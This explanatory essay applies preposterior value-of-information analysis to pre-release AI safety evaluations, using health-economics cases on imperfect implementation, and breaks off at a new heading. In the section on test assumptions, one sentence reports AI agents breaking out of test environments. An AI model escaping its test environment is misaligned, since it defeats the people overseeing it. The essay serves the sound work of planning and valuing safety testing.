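# Valuing AI safety evaluations before they are run, when developers act on the findings slowly and incompletely

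## Putting a value on a safety evaluation before it is run

A pre-deployment safety evaluation tests an AI model before release to inform the release decision. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, dangerous behaviour such as deceiving users, and weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse. An evaluation costs money, takes expert labour, and can keep a finished model off the market for weeks, so somebody has to judge whether it is worth running before any result exists. Preposterior analysis is a method for making that judgement. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School set it out in 1961, and health economists now use it to compare clinical trials before paying for them.

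Developers test their own models, and so do independent evaluators such as the nonprofit METR, usually by agreement with the developer. Governments have also set up institutes to test models. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network of these institutes, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. The AI Security Institute is the British member and dates from November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before deployment.

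A finding can lead the developer to impose a hold instead of releasing the model as planned. A hold here means delaying the release, limiting access to the model, or adding safeguards first. In Britain, the developer largely decides whether to deploy or hold, and whether to allow an outside test at all. The AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and in September 2026 Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that two of the leading developers might stop sharing theirs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory access to models and a power to stop among the gaps in British regulation.

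The federal arrangements in the United States are also voluntary. By early August 2026 the White House had completed a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack, which developers are invited but not required to join (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). For models above a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the first release to selected partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The executive order behind the framework disclaims any authority to create a licence or permit for AI models (Alston Privacy, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*), so an evaluator can find a danger and still have no say over the release.

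### Beliefs and payoffs

The calculation starts with a decision, such as whether a developer should deploy or hold a finished model without knowing whether it is dangerous. The *prior* is the probability of danger that the developer assigns before the evaluation. The *likelihood* is the probability of each possible result if the model is dangerous and if it is safe, such as how often the evaluation would produce a warning in each case. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into a *posterior*, the probability of danger given the result. If an evaluation produced warnings equally often for dangerous and safe models, the posterior would equal the prior. The more the two rates differ, the more a result changes the developer's belief.

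The prior is usually a judgement rather than a measured frequency, and many statisticians of the 1950s rejected the whole approach for that reason. Raiffa and Schlaifer collected such judgements from engineers and marketing specialists at companies such as DuPont and Ford, and found that the experts were overconfident. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that the ranges which should have contained the true figure half the time contained it only about a third of the time. He answered the complaint about poor inputs with a line from the statistician Jimmy Savage: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." The reply has some force for AI models, since a developer who refuses to state a probability of danger must still decide whether to release the model.

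Making a choice requires payoffs as well as probabilities. Health economists measure payoffs as *net benefit*, the value of an outcome minus its cost, with both on one scale. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, applied this measure to donepezil, then a new drug for Alzheimer's disease. They multiplied the drug's expected gain in quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by the patient's health) by what society would pay for one such year, then subtracted the extra cost of treatment. At their central price of $50,000 per year of healthy life, a treatment that adds a tenth of such a year and costs an extra $3,000 has a net benefit of $2,000. For an AI release, someone must similarly use a single scale to value the good that a safe model would do and the harm that a dangerous one would do.

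Claxton and colleagues argue that the choice of which option to take now should be kept separate from the decision about whether to gather more evidence. In their view, the first should depend only on which option has the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain that estimate is. Uncertainty matters only to the second. A developer can therefore have good reason to think that deploying is the better option on present evidence and still have good reason to pay for a test first.

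### The steps of preposterior analysis

Schlaifer had trained as a classical historian and Greek scholar, and came to teach statistics only because the business school's one statistician had retired. After reading the standard authors, he decided that they had missed a businessman's main problem, which is how to decide under uncertainty, and worked out his own theory. Raiffa, a mathematician, became his tutor and then his co-author. In *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008), Raiffa says that their 1961 book, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, sold perhaps three hundred copies in its first edition. Raiffa also explains Schlaifer's term "pre-posterior distribution", which their students called the "preposterous distribution". It is the probability distribution that a decision-maker gives, before a study, for what the best estimate will be after it.

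Raiffa drew the problem as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker chooses a study, with "no study" as one of the choices. Chance then supplies the result. The decision-maker picks an act, and finally the truth comes out and determines the payoff. The analyst solves the tree from the far end backwards, because nobody can tell what a result is worth without knowing what the decision-maker would do with it. In practice this means five steps:

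1. List every result that the study could produce, and work out the probability of each.
2. For each result, use Bayes' rule to find the posterior.
3. For each result, find the option with the highest expected net benefit under that posterior.
4. Average these highest values, weighting each by the probability of its result.
5. Subtract the expected net benefit of the option that looks best now, without the study.

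What remains is the *expected value of sample information*, or EVSI: the expected gain from deciding after this particular study instead of before it. Write d for an option, θ for the unknown truth, X for the result and NB(d, θ) for the net benefit of option d when the truth is θ. With E for an expected value, the formula is

EVSI = E over X { max over d of E[ NB(d, θ) | X ] } − max over d of E[ NB(d, θ) ].

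The last term is the value of the *baseline*, meaning what the decision-maker would do without the study. It matters as much as the first term, because a hold that the developer would have chosen anyway adds nothing to the evaluation's value.

Replacing the study by an oracle that reveals θ gives the *expected value of perfect information*:

EVPI = E{ max over d of NB(d, θ) } − max over d of E[ NB(d, θ) ].

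No study of θ can be worth more than this. EVPI is also much easier to compute than EVSI, since it needs no model of how the study produces its results, and analysts often use it as a first screen. If a study costs more than the EVPI, there is no need to look further. A lower cost is not enough to justify the study, however, as Claxton and colleagues point out, because a real study falls short of the oracle. The proper test is the *expected net benefit of sampling*:

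ENBS = EVSI for everyone affected − cost of the study.

The number of people affected matters in medicine because one trial informs the treatment of a whole population of patients, so a small gain per patient can justify a large trial. The best of several possible studies is the one with the highest expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). If none has a positive ENBS, the decision-maker should act on present evidence.

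The steps are simple to state but can be very hard to carry out when there are many possible results. Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues (2023), in *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process*, quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that the question of sample size is "embarrassingly difficult to answer". Exact formulas exist for only a few kinds of problem, so analysts mostly simulate. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, a 2025 analysis of an online programme to help people keep weight off, compares 24 designs for a trial that had not yet been run. For each design, the analysts simulated 3,000 trial outcomes and estimated how much the trial's results would improve the later decision on average.

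### A worked example

A case with two possible truths and two possible results needs no simulation. Suppose that a developer has finished a model which is dangerous with probability 0.1 and safe with probability 0.9. Holding the model counts as zero. Compared with holding, deploying a safe model gains 100 and deploying a dangerous one loses 600. The units are arbitrary, and the payoffs cover everyone whom the release affects. An evaluation is available at a cost of 20. It ends in a *flag*, which is a warning, or in a *pass*. It flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. (These are round numbers for illustration and describe no real evaluation.)

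Without the evaluation, deploying has an expected net benefit of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30. Holding has a net benefit of zero, so the baseline is to deploy.

With the evaluation, there are four possible outcomes. The last column shows the probability of each multiplied by the net benefit of deploying.

| Model | Result | Probability | Net benefit if deployed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
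| Dangerous | Flag | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | −600 | −48 |
| Safe | Flag | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | +100 | +9 |
| Dangerous | Pass | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | −600 | −12 |
| Safe | Pass | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | +100 | +81 |

The two flag rows add up to −39 and the two pass rows to +69. Together they make 30, as they must, since a developer who deploys whatever the result is simply follows the baseline. But a developer who has seen the result can treat the two branches differently. After a flag, deploying contributes −39 and holding contributes 0, so the better act is to hold. After a pass, deploying contributes +69 and is clearly better. The expected net benefit of deciding after the evaluation is therefore 0 + 69 = 69, and

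EVSI = 69 − 30 = 39.

An oracle would let the developer deploy every safe model and hold every dangerous one. That would be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so EVPI = 90 − 30 = 60. The evaluation captures about two thirds of what perfect information would bring. After its cost,

ENBS = 39 − 20 = 19,

and the developer should run it. Had the price been 50, the evaluation would have passed the EVPI screen (50 is less than 60) and still have been a bad purchase.

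The evaluation is worth 39 because, by holding after a flag, the developer avoids an expected loss of 48 from dangerous models and gives up an expected gain of 9 from safe ones. If an evaluation flags a share s of dangerous models and a share f of safe ones, its value in this example is 60s − 90f when that figure is positive, and zero otherwise. A one-percentage-point rise in f lowers the value more than the same rise in s increases it, because there are nine safe models for every dangerous one.

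A flag has probability 0.17, and 0.08 of that comes from dangerous models, so the posterior probability that a flagged model is dangerous is 0.08/0.17, or about 47%. More than half of all flags are therefore false alarms. Holding a flagged model is still the right response, because the loss from a dangerous release is six times the gain from a safe one. After a pass, the probability of danger falls to 0.02/0.83, or about 2.4%. The evaluation differs from an oracle because of its false alarms and the 0.02 probability that the model is dangerous, passes and is deployed.

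### When a study is worth nothing

In the example, deploying beats holding as long as the probability of danger is below 1 in 7, or about 14%. The prior is 10%, and a flag raises the probability to 47%, which changes the developer's best choice from deploying to holding. All of the evaluation's value comes from that change. If no result could raise the probability above 1 in 7, the developer would choose the same act in the third step every time, the average in the fourth step would equal the baseline, and EVSI would be zero.

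Suppose the developer could run the same evaluation on a model that it thinks is dangerous with probability 0.01. A flag would raise that probability to about 7.5%, more than seven times the original figure, but deploying would still be the better option. The evaluation is therefore worth nothing for this decision, even if it is free to run. If the developer instead thinks the model is dangerous with probability 0.5, the baseline is to hold, and even a pass leaves the probability of danger at 18%, too high for release. EVSI is again zero, although perfect information would be worth 50. This evaluation has positive value only for priors between about 2% and 43%, and its value is greatest at the prior where the developer has no preference between deploying and holding.

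Weak tests fail for the same reason. With a prior of 10%, a flag changes the decision only if the evaluation flags dangerous models more than 1.5 times as often as safe ones. A test that flagged 12% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would provide some information, but no result from it could justify a hold.

When a developer is choosing between deploying and holding, the first few tests may be worth nothing, because the developer would deploy whatever the results. Estimating a quantity is different, because any improvement in the estimate helps a little. Fleischhacker and colleagues study a decision-maker who must forecast a number and whose loss grows with the square of the error. In that setting, n observations yield a share n/(n + α) of the value of knowing the full distribution, where α is the number of observations the prior counts for, so even the first observation has some value.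 If the prior counts for 20 observations, 20 new ones yield half of that value and 180 yield nine tenths.

A value of zero always applies to a particular decision. An evaluation that cannot affect this release may still guide the training of the next model, or the precautions of a hospital that plans to use the present one. An analyst who wants to count those decisions has to add them to the calculation, with their own options and payoffs. Preposterior analysis assigns no value to reassurance, or to knowledge that nobody will use.

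### Why free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker

For a single decision-maker who maximises expected utility, EVSI can be zero but not negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on little evidence correctly states what that evidence supports. Good showed that someone who looks at free evidence before acting can expect to do at least as well as someone who does not. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Raiffa and Schlaifer's book, whose influence Good acknowledged, and a 1954 proof by Savage, to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

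The proof uses each option's contribution to expected net benefit under each result. In the example, deploying contributes −39 under a flag and +69 under a pass, and holding contributes 0 under both. A developer who decides now must choose one option for both results, so they add up each option's contributions and take the larger total, which is 30 for deploying against 0 for holding. A developer who waits takes the larger contribution under each result and then adds them, which gives 0 plus 69. Choosing separately under each result can never give a lower sum than choosing one option for all of them, because a developer who chooses separately can still pick the same option every time. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz puts it, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two are equal only if one option is best under every result, in which case the study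 is worthless, as in the earlier case.

Skyrms illustrates the same fact with a graph in *The Value of Knowledge*, plotting the value of the best available act against the probability of danger. In the example, the value falls in a straight line from 100 at a probability of zero to 0 at 1 in 7, then stays flat because the developer holds at any higher probability. The curve therefore bends upward at 1 in 7. The evaluation moves the developer's probability from the prior of 10% to 47% after a flag or 2.4% after a pass. Weighted by the chances of each result, these posteriors must average 10%, because a developer who expected on average to be more worried after the test should already be more worried. Because the curve bends upward, splitting the prior into two posteriors can raise the average value but never lower it. The value of the best act is 30 at the prior, 0 at 47% and about 83 at 2.4%.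 The weighted average of the last two is 69, and the rise of 39 over the value at the prior is the EVSI.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the mathematician David Blackwell asked a related question about when one study is better than another for every decision that anyone might face. He called a study more informative than a second if, whatever acts are available, the decision-maker can achieve with the first every pattern of expected losses that the second allows. He showed that this holds whenever the second study is equivalent to the first with random noise added. For problems with only two possible truths, such as safe and dangerous, he also proved the converse. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a modern proof that the two conditions are equivalent for any finite number of truths. Good's result is a special case. Adding enough noise to any study produces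 one that reveals nothing and is worth zero, so no study can be worth less than zero.

To add noise to the example, suppose half of all flags reach the developer as passes. The developer then sees flags for 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and the evaluation's value falls from 39 to 19.5. No set of payoffs would make the noisy version more valuable than the original.

Many pairs of evaluations cannot be ranked this way. One example is the original test and a stricter one that flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, since neither is a noisy copy of the other. With the payoffs above, the stricter test is worth 36 and the original 39. If a dangerous release lost 1,200 instead of 600, the baseline would be to hold the model, and the stricter test would be worth 60 and the original 57. Which evaluation is better therefore depends on the payoffs as well as the tests' statistics.

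### The assumption about what happens next

Skyrms lists the assumptions behind Good's proof. The proof uses Savage's version of expected utility theory and fails in at least one rival version. It also assumes that the study does not disturb the thing being studied. His example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Safety evaluations can violate this assumption too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments. Where a test carries such a risk, any estimate of its value has to subtract the expected harm from an escape as well as the evaluator's fee.

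For a safety evaluation, the most important condition in the proof is that the decision-maker knows in advance that they will update correctly on the result and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly but always picks the worst act. In the example, such a developer would deploy after a flag and hold after a pass, for an expected net benefit of −39. That is 69 below the baseline, so the developer would do better without the evaluation.

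Preposterior analysis builds this condition into its third step. *Heresy in Decision Analysis* (*Decision Sciences*) points out that analysts commonly treat one later act as certain once the result is known, and that the logic does not require this. An analyst could instead assign probabilities to the possible later acts, and the standard calculation would be a special case. The standard calculation also assumes that, without a study, the developer would fully carry out whatever already looks best. Where that is untrue, better execution has value even without new information, which health economists call the expected value of perfect implementation.

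The condition was reasonable for a statistician advising a businessman about his own stock of goods, because the man who paid for the survey also read it and placed the order. In the example, the entire EVSI of 39 comes from the flag branch, where the developer holds the model instead of deploying it. The developer gets the full value only if whoever reads the flag also decides on the release, uses the same payoffs as whoever valued the evaluation, and holds the model immediately and completely. If the payoffs differ, the evaluation's value can even be negative.

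## Separating the value of knowing from the value of acting

Doctors do not always act on evidence either. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has advised the health service since 1999 on which treatments are worth their cost. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008), in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, point out that NICE had no power to make practitioners follow its guidance, and that compliance varied. Practitioners may face different incentives from the policy maker, disagree about what is worth paying for, or lack information the policy maker has. A health service with a single budget can therefore spend money on research into which treatment is best, or on getting doctors to use the treatment that already looks best.

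Earlier "payback" methods counted a trial's effect on medical practice as part of its return. Fenwick and colleagues objected that a trial is not the only way to change practice and may not be a cheap one, so a funder cannot use a combined figure to choose between a trial and, say, a training campaign. They proposed valuing the information from a trial separately from the change in practice. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* (Heggie, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 studies that bring implementation into economic evaluation and traced the largest group, 16 studies, to this proposal.

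### Four states of the world

In the framework, information and implementation are each either at their current level or perfect. Implementation means the share of eligible patients who receive each option. It is perfect when every patient receives the option with the highest expected net benefit. Each of the four combinations has an expected net benefit per patient.

| | Current information | Perfect information |
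|---|---|---|
| **Current implementation** | A | B |
| **Perfect implementation** | C | D |

Write r(d) for the share of patients who now receive option d, and r*(d) for the share who would receive it after research had removed all uncertainty. Then

A = Σ over d of r(d) × E[ NB(d, θ) ]

B = E{ Σ over d of r*(d) × NB(d, θ) }

C = max over d of E[ NB(d, θ) ]

D = E{ max over d of NB(d, θ) }.

Cell A is the present situation, in which some patients receive the better treatment and some the worse, so its value is an average weighted by the present share of patients on each. In cell B somebody has discovered which treatment is best, but patients still receive a mixture. In cell C every patient receives the treatment that looks best on present evidence, and in cell D every patient receives the one that is actually best.

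Four differences between the cells matter:

- EVPI = D − C. The standard calculation uses only the bottom row of the table, where implementation is perfect both before and after the research.
- The *expected value of perfect implementation*, or EVPIM, is C − A. It is the gain from fully carrying out the action that already looks best, with no new information.
- The "realizable" EVPI is B − A. It is what perfect information would bring if nobody made a separate effort to change practice.
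- The expected value of "perfection" is D − A, which equals EVPI plus EVPIM.

EVPIM is an upper limit, just as EVPI is. A campaign to change practice that costs more than the EVPIM cannot be worthwhile. For a cheaper campaign, the analyst still has to estimate how much it would increase uptake.

For their main results, Fenwick and colleagues assumed that research alone does not change uptake, so r* equals r. Cell B then equals cell A, and the realizable EVPI is zero. They knew this assumption was too simple and relaxed it later.

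### Three treatments

The three economists applied the framework to treatments that NICE had already ruled on: orlistat for obesity, zanamivir for influenza, and the removal of healthy wisdom teeth to prevent later problems. They built a simple model of each and valued a quality-adjusted life-year at £30,000. The table below shows pounds per patient, except in the last two columns, which show totals for everyone eligible over eight years.

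| | Share receiving the best option | A and B | C | D | EVPI | EVPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlistat | 0.504 | £82 | £163 | £187 | £2.0m | £6.8m |
| Zanamivir | 0.0034 | £0.02 | £7 | £14 | £5.6m | £6.6m |
| Wisdom teeth | 0.20 | £20 | £99 | £99 | about zero | £5.7m |

About half of the eligible patients were taking orlistat, so the health service was getting about half of the £163 per patient that the drug offered. Across about 83,000 patients, the remaining £81 each comes to £6.8m, which is the EVPIM. Removing all doubt about the drug would add only £24 per patient, or £2.0m, less than a third of the gain from extending its use to every eligible patient.

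For zanamivir, the value of knowing and the value of acting are close. Only 458 patients received the drug in 2000–2001, out of an estimated 136,000 eligible each year. A few pounds were at stake per patient, and the totals are large only because influenza affects so many people.

The wisdom teeth case is different because more research had almost no value. NICE's *Guidance on the extraction of wisdom teeth*, issued in 2000, recommended that the health service stop removing healthy impacted teeth as a precaution. Fenwick and colleagues estimated that 80% of patients with healthy wisdom teeth were having them removed. In their model there was almost no doubt that leaving the teeth alone was better, so C and D are equal and EVPI is about zero. Yet the service was losing £79 per patient. Even with so many patients receiving the wrong treatment, another trial could only have repeated an answer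 that dentists were not following. Any money was better spent on changing what dentists did, up to a limit of £5.7m.

That answer later proved less secure than the model implied. *Prophylactic removal of impacted mandibular third molars* (Hounsome, Pilkington and colleagues, 2020) found no randomised trial that supported or refuted preventive removal. Its own exploratory model estimated that preventive removal would cost £11,741 per quality-adjusted life-year, low enough for the health service to fund. NICE began reviewing its guidance in 2016 and discontinued the review in January 2024. The earlier model had drawn on one trial with fewer than 300 patients. An EVPI of zero means that resolving the uncertainty included in a model would not change the decision, but the model may omit uncertainty that could.

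Knowing can also be worth more than acting. *Value of information and value of implementation* (Hoomans, Fenwick and colleagues, 2008) applied the framework to advanced prostate cancer and found an EVPI of over £13m and an EVPIM of over £4m. The balance depends partly on how close the treatments are in expected net benefit. When they are almost equal, moving patients from one to the other gains almost nothing, but learning which is better may gain a good deal.

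The balance between the value of knowing and the value of acting also shifts as evidence builds up. In *How to estimate the health benefits of additional research*, Claxton, Griffin and colleagues (2015) went back through the trials of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, and calculated both values in deaths averted per year in Britain. After an early European trial, there was a 31% chance that the drug raised mortality. Removing that doubt could have averted up to 6,264 deaths a year, and giving the drug to all eligible patients was expected to avert 7,609. After two later trials, more research could have averted at most 306 and then 27 deaths a year, while using the drug was still expected to avert 6,138 and then 7,125.

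Acting early can make it harder to learn more later, an effect the four cells do not show. In 2001 NICE approved a class of Alzheimer's drugs despite doubts about their long-term effects. A large public trial of those effects then could not recruit enough patients because the drugs were widely available, so moving from cell A to cell C had made it harder to reach cell D.

### How information can lower the value of a decision

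Research usually has some effect on practice even if nobody promotes the findings, so Fenwick and colleagues also let r* differ from r. For orlistat, where "no treatment" counts as zero, their formula reduces to

realizable EVPI = £163 × (new share − 0.504).

If uptake rose to 60%, the gain would be about £16 per patient. If it fell to 40%, the research would result in a loss of about £17 per patient, or £1.4m across the population, excluding the cost of the study itself.

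Fenwick and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Practitioners may misread a confused message, or they may read it correctly but act on something other than net benefit. For example, a trial can strengthen the evidence that a treatment works, and so lead doctors to prescribe it more, while also showing that it is not worth its price. Good's proof does not cover such practitioners, so the paper's early statement that B can never be lower than A is not always true.

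Fenwick and colleagues also contradict their formulas when they write that the realizable EVPI equals the ordinary EVPI once everyone receives orlistat. By their formula, cell B is then £163 and the realizable EVPI is £81, which is the EVPIM, whereas the EVPI is £24. Because the new share is fixed whatever the research finds, every patient receives orlistat, even when perfect information would have shown it to be the worse choice. The whole gain therefore comes from wider use of a drug that already looked best. If practice followed the truth exactly, B would equal D and the realizable EVPI would be £105. Information itself adds value only if uptake depends on the findings, a link that *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) criticises most earlier methods for leaving out.

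### A real study and a partial response

No funder can buy perfect information, and few health services reach perfect implementation. *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2015) therefore adds a column for sample information (the results of one particular study) and a row for improved implementation (uptake that rises but stays below 100%).

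Andronis and Barton's case is a proposed trial in advanced lung cancer. Doctors combined gemcitabine with either cisplatin or carboplatin, and patients were split equally between the two. On existing evidence, cisplatin was £175 cheaper per patient and added 0.017 quality-adjusted life-years, but the probability that it was better value was only 58%. The trial would have had 450 patients in each arm. About 5,680 new patients a year faced the choice, and Andronis and Barton assumed that the results would stay useful for five years. After talking to experts in commissioning cancer treatment, they also assumed that the share of patients on the drug favoured by the trial would rise by five percentage points a year, from 50% to a ceiling of 75%.

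The table gives the expected net benefit for all patients over the five years, in millions of pounds.

| | Current information | Sample information | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current implementation** | A: 284.08 | K: 284.08 | B: 284.08 |
| **Improved implementation** | M: 286.28 | O: 292.12 | N: 293.81 |
| **Perfect implementation** | C: 293.12 | L: 318.11 | D: 324.12 |

The ordinary EVSI is L − C, or £24.99m. It assumes that every patient receives the better drug from the day the trial reports. The *implementation-adjusted EVSI* replaces this ideal response with the expected one. Andronis and Barton calculate it as O − A, or £8.04m. If the trial costs £10m, it produces a net gain of about £15m using the ordinary figure, but a net loss of almost £2m using the adjusted one.

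A rough check shows where the adjusted value of £8.04m comes from. If all patients moved to the better drug at once, the gain over present practice would be L − A, or £34.03m. Uptake instead climbs from 50% to 75%, and its average of 62.5% is a quarter of the way from 50% to 100%. The adjusted value is therefore close to a quarter of £34.03m, though slightly below it.

The table also lets us split the £8.04m into two parts. Raising cisplatin's share along the same path without a trial would be worth M − A, or £2.20m. The other £5.84m, O − M, comes from the chance that the trial will favour carboplatin and move patients to it instead. The £2.20m counts as part of the trial's value only if nothing else would have raised cisplatin's share. Andronis and Barton assume this by using cell A as their baseline, a choice that other health economists have disputed. Cell K, where the trial reports but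 prescribing stays the same, has the same value as cell A.

The adjusted value is sensitive to the time horizon (the period over which the decision still matters) and to the ceiling on uptake.

| Assumption | EVSI | Adjusted EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, 75% ceiling | £24.99m | £8.04m |
| Two years | £10.51m | £3.45m |
| Ten years | £46.03m | £14.35m |
| Twenty years | £78.66m | £22.99m |
| 85% ceiling | £24.99m | £11.38m |
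| 95% ceiling | £24.99m | £14.72m |

The ordinary EVSI is calculated assuming full uptake, so the ceiling does not affect it. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the ceiling adds £3.34m to the adjusted value, so the £10m trial would break even at a ceiling of about 81%. Even with a ceiling of 95%, the adjusted value is only 59% of the ordinary one, because uptake takes five years to reach that ceiling.

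The two-year figure is probably too high. In the main case, the adjusted gains are £0.30m in the first year and £1.00m in the second, so a trial whose results became useless after two years would return about £1.3m. Uptake would have to reach its maximum within those two years for the return to be £3.45m. A short horizon reduces the trial's value much more when doctors change practice at their usual pace, because most of the gain then comes after the horizon ends.

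Andronis and Barton concede that any forecast of uptake is a guess, but answer that analysts already guess how long results will stay useful and what a year of healthy life is worth. The ordinary EVSI also assumes a level of uptake, 100% on the first day, which is almost certainly wrong. A more serious weakness, which Heggie and colleagues note, is that the pace and ceiling of uptake stay the same whatever the trial finds. One would expect a decisive result to persuade more doctors than a narrow one. In *Assessing the Expected Value of Research Studies in Reducing Uncertainty*, Grimm, Dixon and Stevens (2017) base the path of uptake on adoption curves that they elicit from experts.

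### The four cells in a release decision

In medicine, r is a share of patients, and thousands of doctors separately decide how to treat them. Usually only one decision-maker controls the release of an AI model, so r is better read as the probability that the developer deploys or holds. In a staged release, r could instead be the share of customers who get access, but most methods for valuing implementation assume that each further patient brings the same cost and benefit, according to Heggie and colleagues. Harm from a dangerous model doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion to access, since the first tenth of customers may include the one who misuses it.

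In the running example, deploying a safe model is worth 100, deploying a dangerous one is worth −600, and holding is worth zero. If the developer will deploy regardless of what anyone finds, cells A and B both equal the value of deploying on present evidence, because the developer ignores the oracle. Cell C is the value of the option that looks best now, and cell D is the value of deploying only safe models. These values depend on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

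| Probability of danger | A and B | C | D | EVPI | EVPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| 50% | −250 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| 100% | −600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The bottom row is similar to the wisdom teeth example. Everyone knows that the model is dangerous, and the developer releases it anyway. Another evaluation would be worthless, but a measure that ensured the release was held, such as a legal power to stop it, would be worth up to 600. At a 50% probability that the model is dangerous, an evaluation could still be informative, but getting the developer to hold the release on present evidence is worth five times as much as perfect information.

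At 10%, EVPIM is zero because the developer's plan to deploy is already the right one on present evidence. But Fenwick and colleagues note that the value of perfect implementation can also be measured in the other column of the table, as D − B, where it is 60. The oracle and a firm commitment to choose the best option add this 60 only together, because the developer ignores the oracle without the commitment and already chooses the best option without the oracle. The same is true of the actual evaluation, which adds its EVSI of 39 only when combined with the commitment. Before a flag appears, a developer who would hold after one and a developer who would not are both preparing to deploy, so their present plans don't show which of them would make the evaluation worth its cost of 20.

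## When the response depends on the result

A single rate of uptake cannot distinguish a developer who would hold a release after an evaluation flags a problem from one who would not. The fixed path of uptake in Andronis and Barton's lung cancer example has the same limitation. Uptake in such a model is the same after a trial with 900 patients as after one with 90, so the model leaves out one reason for running a large trial, which is to persuade more doctors.

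The alternative is a *response function*, m(X), which gives how far people would take up each option if the result were X.

### Uptake that rises with the strength of the evidence

The biostatistician Andrew Willan and the health economist Simon Eckermann proposed such a rule in *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation* (2010). Earlier methods for choosing trial size had assumed perfect implementation. Willan and Eckermann applied their model to two recent trials and reported that dropping this assumption had a "profound effect" on both the best sample size and the expected net gain.

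The model starts from the *incremental net benefit*, which is the net benefit of the new treatment minus that of the old one. Let b be the current estimate of it and v the variance of that estimate. The strength of the evidence is then

z = b / √v,

which rises when the new treatment looks better and also when the estimate becomes more precise. Below a lower threshold γ, no patient receives the new treatment. Above an upper threshold β, every patient does. Between the two, uptake rises in a straight line, (z − γ)/(β − γ). Perfect implementation is the special case in which both thresholds are zero, so that everyone switches as soon as the new treatment looks even slightly better.

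Willan and Eckermann also assume that beliefs about the incremental net benefit follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the trial's own estimate does too. The value of z then corresponds directly to the probability that the new treatment is the better one. A z of zero means 50%, and a z of 2.33 means 99%. The assumption also makes the calculation short. Suppose a trial has n patients in each arm and produces an estimate b̂, and let σ² be the variance of net benefit between patients, summed over the two arms. The prior estimate b₀ and its variance v₀ become

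v₁ = 1 / (1/v₀ + n/σ²)

b₁ = v₁ × (b₀/v₀ + n b̂/σ²).

The new estimate, b₁, is an average of the old estimate and the trial's, with more weight on the more precise one. Its variance, v₁, depends on the trial's size but not its findings, so the planner knows in advance how much precision a trial will add. Only b₁ is still uncertain, so averaging over every possible trial result means averaging over the possible values of b₁.

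In *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Design and Analysis of Randomized Clinical Trials*, Willan analyzed CADET-Hp, a Canadian trial in 288 patients with persistent indigestion. Half took two antibiotics in addition to the standard stomach drug. A year later, 51% of the antibiotic group had few or no symptoms, compared with 37% of the others, and their care had cost about C$53 less per patient. If a successful treatment is worth C$250, the antibiotics have an incremental net benefit of about C$87 per patient and an 88% chance of being the better option.

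To judge whether another trial would be worthwhile, Willan assumed that 80,000 new patients a year face this choice and that the decision matters for 20 years. A new trial could recruit only 1% of them and would need 15 more months for follow-up and analysis.

Under perfect implementation, no trial of any size is worth running. Every patient would get the antibiotics immediately if there were no trial, whereas a trial would keep patients outside it on the old treatment until the results were in. The last 15 months of that wait alone would cost them $8.7m in lost benefit. The remaining uncertainty carries an expected loss of $4.15 per patient, so even perfect information would be worth at most $6.6m over the whole 20 years, which is less than the delay would cost.

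Willan then set the two thresholds at a 75% and a 99% probability that the antibiotics are better. The existing evidence has a z of 1.19, which puts present uptake at about 31%. The best trial now has 486 patients per arm, and its expected net gain (the same quantity as ENBS) is $64.3m. Delay costs less than a third of what it did before, since most patients would have stayed on the old treatment anyway. The trial also raises uptake, to an average of 70%.

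Under the formulas above, a trial of that size would cut the standard deviation of the estimate from $73 to about $35, whatever it found. If the trial repeated the present estimate of $87, z would rise to about 2.5 and uptake would go from 31% to 100%. If the estimate fell by half, uptake would still rise slightly, to about 35%. Doctors in this model respond to certainty as well as to the size of the benefit, so a treatment that looks half as good can gain users because the evidence for it is firmer. Some real doctors may behave like that, but others might use the treatment less because its estimated benefit had shrunk.

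### A formula for any study

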